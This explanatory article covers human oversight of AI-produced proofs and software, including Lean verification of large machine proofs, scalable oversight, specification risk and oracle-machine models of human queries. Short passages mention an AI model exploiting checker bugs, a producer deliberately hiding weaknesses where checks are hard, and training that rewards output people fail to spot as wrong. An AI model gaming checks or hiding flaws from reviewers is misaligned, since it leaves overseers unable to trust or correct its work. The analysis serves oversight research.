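# Human oversight of machine computations too complex for people to verify or understand

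## What does it mean for a computation to be beyond human understanding?

Human oversight of a computation means that a person or group directs a machine's work and answers for the decision to accept it or stop it. Whoever has this responsibility is usually called the overseer. Oversight is fairly easy when the program is short, because a programmer who doubts the output can trace the steps that produced it. But AI systems now produce proofs, software and research that nobody reads in full, while people still decide what the systems should work on and what to do with the results. An overseer may check a finished result, which means testing whether it is correct, with or without understanding how the machine reached it. An overseer may also steer the computation, which means influencing it while it runs.

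How much of either a person can do depends on what puts the work out of reach.

### Size, speed and unfamiliar ideas

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with the velocity growing to infinity. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours and produced 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. When Gamburd wrote, shortly after the release, nobody had publicly said that they had read the whole proof.

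Part of the difficulty is size. A reader who spent ten seconds on each of about 600,000 lines of Lean would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and would learn only that each line looked all right.

Speed is a separate problem. If all ten thousand agents ran throughout, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, and a person watching one agent at a time during office hours would need more than four centuries to see it all. Speed is a bigger problem for people who want to steer the work than for those who only want to check it, because checking can wait until the machine has finished.

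A machine's work can also rest on ideas that no person has. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that future AI research may use concepts alien to human ones, or rules of thumb that a machine has learned from vast amounts of data. Chess offers a small, real example. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI model and that looked new when compared with human games. Nobody had words for these concepts, so the researchers turned them into puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles, and all four then played such positions better.

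People may therefore be able to learn an idea that no person has yet had. The result is only partly encouraging, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another machine could not learn, and few overseers know their field as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

### The four colour dispute

Philosophers have long argued about unreadable proofs, such as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed configurations, small arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in that map. They then showed that a map containing any of these could be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption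 that the original map was the smallest. The list had 1,834 configurations, and Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the computer took over a month to get through them.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem was not a traditional proof. According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), a traditional proof convinces people, can be formalised, and is surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check it definitively by hand. Nobody could check the computer's part of this proof in a lifetime. Anyone who accepted the theorem was therefore trusting the computer, much as a physicist trusts an instrument, and Tymoczko concluded that the proof had introduced an experiment into mathematics.

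Several philosophers thought this went too far. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, and that an argument does not become a different kind of thing because one reader cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker held that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a computer performs it, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz partly agreed with Tymoczko, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

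Some of the disagreement comes from the word "surveyability". Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko sometimes used it to mean taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. They borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The distinction matters a good deal now because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks formal proofs, can verify every step without helping its user understand why the steps prove the theorem.

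### Knowing that, knowing why, and directing the work

The mathematician William Thurston thought the quarrel over the four-color theorem had little to do with whether the theorem was true and came from a continuing desire to understand the proof (quoted in Avigad 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*). More than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Robin Thomas, who had helped find a second, shorter computer proof, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

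Avigad shows the difference between knowing that and knowing why with a much smaller theorem. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof is a line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying it out, but that doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

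Both proofs leave the reader equally certain, but someone who has understood the second will also want to replace i with a square root of −2, and will find that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave in the same way. Checking the algebra alone gives a reader little reason to try that.

Directing the work is therefore a further ability. Understanding helps with it, but a person can have either without the other. A research manager can choose sensibly between two projects without following the details of either, based on past results and a sense of what would be useful. A person may also understand a finished proof perfectly without having influenced it.

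In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an extreme case, a machine that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, uses the example to argue that such a machine would not put an end to proving. Proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems that a true-or-false answer doesn't provide.

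### Opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity for a running process, whereas surveyability concerns a finished argument. Much of the later literature starts from this definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps on which the credibility of the output depends. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human nature. Humphreys counted most computer simulations as essentially opaque because they are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand in practice.

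The definition's weak spot is the phrase "relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the definition depends heavily on how finely one divides the process. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the model in a given year, a scientist can know quite a lot about them. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is hard to see why each addition should matter. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version is more useful for oversight, where the practical question is usually how much a person can understand with a given effort.

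Programs that look alike from the outside can differ in whether people can say how they work. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which configuration their program was examining and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey ask the reader to imagine a neural network that sorts maps by whether four colours suffice and has never made a mistake in testing. Its makers would know exactly how they had trained it and could print out every number inside it, but they could not say what method it uses to judge a map, so they could not correct that method.

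### The quantity argument

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the number of actions AI systems take is a more central problem for oversight than actions nobody could ever understand. Shlegeris thinks people who worry about oversight dwell too much on the latter. A person would eventually understand any one of the more central actions after enough investigation, but no project has enough human labour to investigate them all. Each project in effect limits the labour it spends per action, and that limit determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find.

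The discussion below the essay gives an example. Someone asks an agent to fix a software fault, and the agent writes code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer then has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, such as by opening a security hole. The reviewer can look through everything the agent did, and needs to know only how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. Reviewing one change is an ordinary job, but if agents submit a thousand changes a day and each takes an hour to review, the work requires 125 people working eight-hour days.

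Shlegeris also distinguishes between having too few reviews and getting them too late. Hiring more reviewers helps with the shortage but does much less to reduce delay, and an agent that needs approval before a risky step sits idle while it waits.

Shlegeris acknowledges limits to the argument. Some actions could be so subtle that a project's entire budget would not be enough to assess them, at which point the difference between "too expensive" and "impossible" no longer matters. The argument also applies mainly to early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. Gamburd looks further ahead and expects proofs too alien and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs for passing the checker but not for being legible.

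But that is a forecast, and the current cases fit Shlegeris's view better. Gamburd grants that people can presumably still read the Navier–Stokes proof. A month earlier, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had obtained a related result with machine assistance, and Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Mathematics may make the quantity argument look stronger than it is, since more time usually brings a person closer to the truth in mathematics but often does not elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024). A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable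 experts may disagree about it.

People judge many fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Those physicists were able and had decades to think about it, but they changed their minds only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and then Einstein's theory of 1905.

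Size and fuzziness vary independently. The Navier–Stokes proof is enormous but precise, while a one-page recommendation on whether a new AI model is safe to release is fuzzy. An overseer can read all of that recommendation and still get the decision wrong.

Poor judgement also affects language models, because developers train them partly on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. This improves the model if the raters judge well, but if they judge badly, it learns to produce whatever they approve of, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that people overlook.

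### Scalable oversight and the parts left to people

Attempts to deal with these problems are generally called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training a system towards a goal that takes too much time or money for people to evaluate often. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Shlegeris is in effect arguing that people should remember the older meaning. The term now covers methods for supervising AI on any task that people cannot evaluate well unaided, whatever the reason.

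These methods have to work for runs that can last for days. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person may still play several parts in a long run. Suppose an agent is rewriting a hospital's booking software. The overseer sets the aim, including what must not change. Halfway through, the agent may ask whether old records have to stay readable, and the overseer answers. The overseer may also choose between repairing the existing system and replacing it, judge the finished version, or stop the work at any point. Stopping can only prevent a bad result, whereas answering a real question from the agent can change the output.

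Opinions differ on which parts of the human role will last. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) expects framing problems and creative judgement to become more valuable as machines take over routine work. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, fears that mathematicians will end up rubber-stamping lists of theorems they no longer understand. Bowkis and colleagues outline an intermediate path for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. At first, people set the targets and weigh the evidence themselves. Later, AI agents propose the directions and the measures of success, and people act like a funding body, which can choose between proposals and withhold money but is seldom present when a researcher decides what to try next.

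## When can a result be trusted though nobody understands how it was reached?

A person can sometimes confirm a machine's answer with near certainty without knowing anything about how the machine found it. Matrix multiplication is a good first example because the test for checking the answer is short enough to follow completely, and anyone can work out its chance of error.

### Checking a product without repeating it

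A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose a machine takes two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a third, C, as their product. C has a million entries, and the schoolbook method uses 1,000 multiplications for each, so recomputing C that way takes a billion multiplications.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to test whether a matrix C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. A coin toss for each of 1,000 positions gives a column r of zeros and ones. The test multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the column this produces with C times r. If C is the product, the two columns always agree. Each run needs three products of a matrix and a column, as Raskhodnikova (2022) notes in *Randomness in Computing*, and each of those takes a million multiplications. Twenty runs take 60 million, about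 a seventeenth of the number needed to recompute the product.

A wrong C can slip through, but Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, gives a short proof that this happens at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row, so row i must satisfy

d · rⱼ + (the rest of row i) = 0

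If coin j is tossed last, the other 999 coins have already fixed the rest of the row's total, and coin j adds either 0 or d. The two possible totals differ, so at most one is zero. A wrong product therefore passes one run with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent runs with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

A small example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose the true product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the machine swaps the columns and returns (6, 5) and (8, 7). If both coins come up 1, the test adds up each row, gets 11 and 15 for both matrices, and misses the swap. If both come up 0, it multiplies every entry by 0 and misses the swap again. If only one comes up 1, it compares a single column and catches the swap. The test therefore catches the error in two of the four possible outcomes.

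Repeating Freivalds's test soon makes its chance of error smaller than the chance of a hardware error. Lecture notes from IRIF (2014), a computer science institute in Paris, cite an IBM estimate that cosmic rays corrupt a given byte of memory with probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per second. Fifty runs of the test bring the bound on its error probability below that figure.

The bound holds whether the error comes from a programming slip or deliberate cheating, provided that the machine commits to C before it has access to the coin tosses. Teaching slides from Georgetown University present a variant of the test in which an untrusted "prover" supplies the answer and a verifier with far less computing power checks it.

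### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* gives its size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines of Lean.

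No paper accompanied the proof. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge also acknowledged in writing not having mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody could explain the whole proof when it appeared.

A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They could do this because Lean has a kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. But Lean's acceptance of a proof does not by itself show that the intended theorem has been proved. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any such claim in *…and the proof is checked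 in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, and the certification answered each of them. As summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the questions are whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem and not a different one under the same name, and whether the proof gets through only because of a bug in the kernel.

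### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from what its writer intended. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean that looks like this theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because the statement is well-formed, even though it is false.

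The Riemann statement was more trustworthy, since it already belonged to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. Even so, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the version Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction yields a meaningless one there. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the statement now excludes s = 1 explicitly.

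Compiling a proof of this size takes powerful hardware. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, needed 52 hours on a 20-core machine to compile all the files. Dozens of people reported compiling them all within a day of the release. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on an earlier proof, Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had asked for Buzzard's opinion, but Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

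Code can prove something other than the theorem it names, because a large library can redefine a symbol so that the last line reads "Riemann hypothesis" but means something else. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs found that this statement matches the theorem in Alpöge's library. Someone could also fake a proof by adding its conclusion as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by showing that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte.

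The kernel itself can still be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

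In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the field, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. But De Moura's postmortem, two days later, reported that an AI model specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore does help, though it helps less when people are looking for pairs of bugs, one in each checker.

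Mathematicians checking the Riemann proof had a stronger tool in con-leche, a checker that Joachim Breitner had just finished. De Moura (2026) states in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still break this guarantee, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in another language with a proof that it follows the same checking method.

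These checkers are not entirely independent of one another. Claude wrote con-leche and its reliability proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is why it matters that nanoda and other third-party checkers agree. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner knew of no AI agent that had exploited a Lean bug without being asked to.

Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and such a program could in principle tamper with the checker. The community therefore exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of data, which a checker can read without running any of it. Sutherland records that the checker nanoda took 28 minutes on this export, and another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

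### What people still had to read and trust

The shorter edition of the proof, which another Anthropic employee released five days later, includes guidance for users on what to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for the statement, including the version for Dirichlet L-functions (a family of functions related to the zeta function), and about five more for the list of axioms. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those lines in a few minutes.

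Those lines use names such as riemannZeta, however, which depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A reader doesn't have to trace them all, because Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function obeys Euler's product formula, equals π²/6 at 2, and satisfies the equation Riemann found relating its values at s and 1 − s. A mistaken definition would be very unlikely to have all three properties.

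There is less reason to trust formal statements in newer subjects. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the statement, in a library written by AI, and has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. This is reasonable evidence against a mistake that makes the list wrong, since the theorem would then be false and could not be proved, but it would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

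Beyond the reading, people had to trust that the checkers, compilers and hardware worked and that Lean's axioms do not contradict each other, but they did not have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

They did not have to understand the steps in between either. An early reader named Nielsen found that the proof passes through a "geometric" condition that is true of everything, and wrongly concluded that the proof was an empty tautology. Schiller traced nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on and confirmed that the empty condition is among them. It would undermine the result only if it were part of the statement being proved. Schiller compares the condition to a certificate with two entries, one trivially true and one recording that 5 = 2 + 3. Anyone who uses the second entry to conclude that 5 = 2 + 3 has a valid proof, whatever the first one contains.

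The certificate also doesn't cover any prose that comes with the code. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as text and as Lean code, and Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof can be valid even if the written argument contains a mistake.

Everyone involved could only accept or reject the proof. They came in after the mathematics was finished, so they could not have made the proof shorter or clearer, or changed what it was about.

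### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Brando Miranda, who supports formal proof as a means of oversight, writes in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, because the checker's approval lends it authority.

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem is fairly harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of it. The dangerous mistakes produce true statements that are much easier to prove than the intended ones. Suppose someone writes that for any positive a, b and c there is *some* n of 3 or more for which aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ differ. This reads almost like Fermat's theorem, which makes the claim for *every* such n, but it takes only three lines to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is bigger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c(a³ + b³), which is c⁴. Therefore aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ differ for n = 3 or n = 4. Lean would accept this proof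 because it is valid.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems with such code and found about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who assumed so from "comes with Lean code" would have been wrong.

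A specification is a precise statement of what a result should achieve. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger that this formal statement differs from what its author meant "specification risk", and make humans responsible for it. The risk is greater in software than in mathematics, because mathematicians have usually agreed for decades on the precise statement of a famous theorem, while somebody has to write the specification for a new program.

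An AI model has rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing a file of under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that copied every file unchanged would also satisfy it, because the specification doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, which is the purpose of compression. The rewritten zlib also passed the library's ordinary tests, which help to check what the proof doesn't cover.

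An overseer could try to add the missing requirement that files get smaller, but no lossless program can shorten every file. There are fewer short files than long ones, so some files would have to share a compressed version. The overseer would need to specify which files should get smaller and by how much, and that depends on what people store.

A specification can also match its author's intent but not the computer that runs the program. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Its mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, and slides from Lean (2026) describe an attack that used the rounding to break the privacy guarantee. A later project, SampCert, used more than 12,000 lines of Lean to prove properties of the noise-generating programs that computers actually run.

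### Is evaluating easier than producing?

In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. For example, it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. Similarly, computer scientists widely believe that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

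Freivalds's test fits the claim, with a roughly seventeenfold saving. The Riemann proof fits it even better, because by Alpöge's own timeline the proof took from 6 October to 16 November, and con-leche checked the exported proof in just over three minutes.

But con-leche was fast because the proof was already in Lean. An informal proof can take an expert much longer to check. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Evaluating the draft may well have been easier than writing it, but it was still many months' work for one unaided expert.

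The claim also depends on what is being evaluated. If an agent reports a bug in a program and gives an input that triggers it, a programmer can check by running the program on that input. If the agent reports that the program has no bugs, the programmer has no comparable test to run. Similarly, adding up the distances on a map can confirm that a route is under 1,000 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest. Leike concedes that a person with an AI assistant may confirm each bug it finds and still miss others. This is awkward for overseers, because they usually most want to know that nothing is wrong.

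Leike himself gives two exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but nobody can forge one without the secret key. So people can sometimes design a task to be easy to check, but a producer can also deliberately make the result hard to check. For example, a programmer who wants to hide a weakness has many places to put it.

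Leike was also unsure whether anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. Their effects take years to appear and are hard to separate from everything else that happened in the meantime. But Leike expected research, including research on AI alignment, to be easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for a paper whose experiment another team can repeat. It is much less clear for judging what the experiment implies about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues count such judgements among the fuzzy tasks where people may be systematically wrong.

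Even if someone could build a proof checker for fuzzy tasks, a person would still have to decide whether the formulas it checked captured what they meant. Miranda is hopeful about how far formal language can reach, and thinks that even love could in principle be expressed mathematically. But no program can check whether such a formula matches what a person means by love. Miranda largely accepts this, and suspects that knowing what a person wants may be inseparable from being a person.

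A proof in Lean is correct if each step is correct, and no later discovery can make it wrong. Arguments about fuzzy questions, such as whether to release a new AI model, lack both properties. Every step may be sensible and the conclusion still wrong, and one new test result can overturn an argument that looked sound the day before.

A developer could formalize such a case for releasing a model in Lean by writing its assumptions as axioms, including the assumption that a model which passes a certain set of tests is safe to release. Lean's kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Anyone who then used Lean to list the axioms, as Sutherland did for the Riemann proof, would find the disputed claim among them.

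## What changes when human input enters the middle of a computation?

The people who certified the Riemann proof could accept or reject it, but they could not change it because it was already finished. Many AI systems instead pause partway through a task to ask a person a question, then use the answer in what they do next. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use an old idea from the theory of computation to work out how much such an answer can affect the result.

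### A machine with an oracle

In the simplest kind of program, the input determines every step. In 1939 Alan Turing described a machine that can consult an "oracle". The machine writes a question on a separate tape and enters a special state. An answer replaces the question in a single step, and the machine continues its program. Turing did not explain how the oracle produces its answers, and said only that it cannot be a machine.

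The possible runs of such a machine form a tree. The trunk is the work it does before its first question, and each possible answer starts a new branch. Each branch that ends produces an output. A given set of answers determines one path through the tree.

Chiodo and colleagues replace the oracle with a person. They do not assume that the person is wise or consistent, and the person may be tired, change their mind or hand over to a colleague halfway through. The important condition is that the developers must write the program without knowing the person's answers. If they knew the answers, they could write them into the program and leave the person out.

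The person can always reply with an emergency stop, which halts the machine without any output. Unrequested input from the person also counts as a reply, because who started the exchange does not affect the computation.

### Which questions matter

A real query is a point where a person's answer can change the output, not just stop the machine. Formally, the tree must fork at that point, and more than one output must remain possible afterwards. An agent that asks which of two files to read first, but would write the same report either way, has not made a real query.

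An example from Chiodo and colleagues shows why a real query needs a careful definition. A machine tries to guess a whole number n, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It asks whether m is even and then whether k is even. Chiodo and colleagues don't count the first question as a real query, because every n is still possible after either answer. The second question counts because its answer, combined with the first, settles whether n is even.

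But if the machine had asked about k first, the question about k would be the one that didn't count, even though the two answers contribute equally. A better test for an overseer, which both questions pass, is whether changing the answer would change the output for at least one set of answers to the other questions.

### One experiment, three set-ups

Suppose an agent is designing an experiment to find out whether a new fertiliser raises wheat yields, and the overseer is a farm manager.

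In **trivial monitoring**, the agent decides the whole design, say 40 plots, two doses and one growing season, and the manager either lets it go ahead or stops it. The agent may ask for approval many times, but none of these requests is a real query. The agent computes a total function, which here means that its instructions alone determine the output.

In **endpoint action**, the agent draws up several complete designs, such as the cheapest, the quickest and the one most likely to detect a small effect. The manager picks one, and the run outputs that choice and ends. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. A reduction solves one problem using answers to another, and a many-one reduction makes a single query to the oracle that supplies those answers and returns the result unchanged.

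In **involved interaction**, the agent makes more than one real query and works between them. It asks what the fertiliser is for, and the manager says it is for farms in dry regions. The agent then asks whether to rent land in a dry region or shelter local plots from the rain. It would have had no reason to ask this if the manager had answered differently. If the manager chooses shelters, the agent works out their cost and asks whether to save money by using fewer plots or testing only one dose. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions and lets each one depend on the earlier answers.

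Write x for the agent's instructions, f for the person, h for the work the machine does, and a₁ and a₂ for two answers. Then:

Trivial monitoring: output = h(x)

Endpoint action: output = f(h(x))

Involved interaction: a₁ = f(h₁(x)), a₂ = f(h₂(x, a₁)), output = h₃(x, a₁, a₂)

Turing and many-one reductions differ even when the machine makes only one query. Suppose a machine must determine whether a program will eventually stop, and its oracle can only answer whether a given program runs forever. A Turing reduction can query the oracle about that program and reverse the answer. A many-one reduction must return the oracle's answer unchanged, and mathematicians can prove that no method the machine could use to choose its question would make that answer correct for every program.

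Computer scientists usually call Turing reductions the weaker kind because they require less of the oracle. Chiodo and colleagues rank them as stronger. Because an organisation has to work with the people it has, they count a set-up as stronger if it can solve more problems with the same person.

### What twenty answers can select

If every real query to a person has two possible answers, one query leads to at most two outcomes, two queries to at most four, and twenty to at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A person who can only stop the machine cannot choose among outcomes, because the machine has a single output and the person can only withhold it.

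The figure for twenty queries is a maximum, because branches can rejoin. Suppose the agent treats the twenty answers as votes between two designs and adopts the first design if it gets at least 11 votes. Any vote could decide the result, so all twenty questions are real queries, but the manager is choosing between only two outcomes.

When the agent fixes all twenty questions in advance, it could in principle replace them with a single choice among 1,048,576 designs at the end. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the computation would be nearly the same, but a person could not realistically make that choice. At ten seconds per design, reading the list would take about 2,900 hours, while answering twenty questions at the same pace takes a little over three minutes.

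The saving is just as large when each question depends on the earlier answers. The tree can then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 different questions, but the manager answers only the twenty on one path. A questionnaire sent beforehand would have to include them all.

Designers may not want the result to depend so much on each answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) calls a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Voting provides some robustness, since one careless answer rarely changes the result. But for the same reason, a manager who is right about a decisive point usually can't change the design by saying so once.

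The number of outcomes also doesn't show what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where the machine waits for approval, from a switch, where it goes ahead unless somebody objects. Both count as trivial monitoring in Chiodo and colleagues' terms if the person can only stop the machine. But if the manager falls ill, a gate leaves the fields unplanted, while a switch lets the experiment go ahead without anyone having looked at its design.

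### Telling the branches apart

Suppose the agent asks a manager who has never studied statistics whether to model differences between plots as fixed or random effects. The manager's answer may change the design, but it steers the experiment no more than a coin toss would.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference between guessing and knowing a little. If the two answers are equally likely to be the right one, a reply that is right with probability p conveys on average

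1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which it is. A completely reliable reply conveys one bit. A reply that is right 50% of the time conveys nothing, and one that is right 60% of the time conveys about 0.03 bits. Twenty reliable replies convey 20 bits, enough to pick out one design from 1,048,576. Twenty replies at 60%, with independent errors, convey about 0.58 bits between them, which is less than one reliable yes or no.

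Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer can make human input more reliable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle whose answers vary randomly and independently each time the same question is asked. Under that assumption, the majority of 101 answers that are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if each answer is right only 50% of the time. The assumption is generous, because a person who misunderstands a question today will probably misunderstand it the same way tomorrow. In practice, the extra answers would have to come from people who make different mistakes.

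These figures apply to questions with a right answer. Chiodo and colleagues stress that many of the questions machines leave to people are about values and have no such answer. The manager knows best whether the company cares more about high yields or low costs, but still needs to know what each answer will lead to. A manager who answers "low costs", expecting cheaper fertiliser, may get an experiment too small to detect anything.

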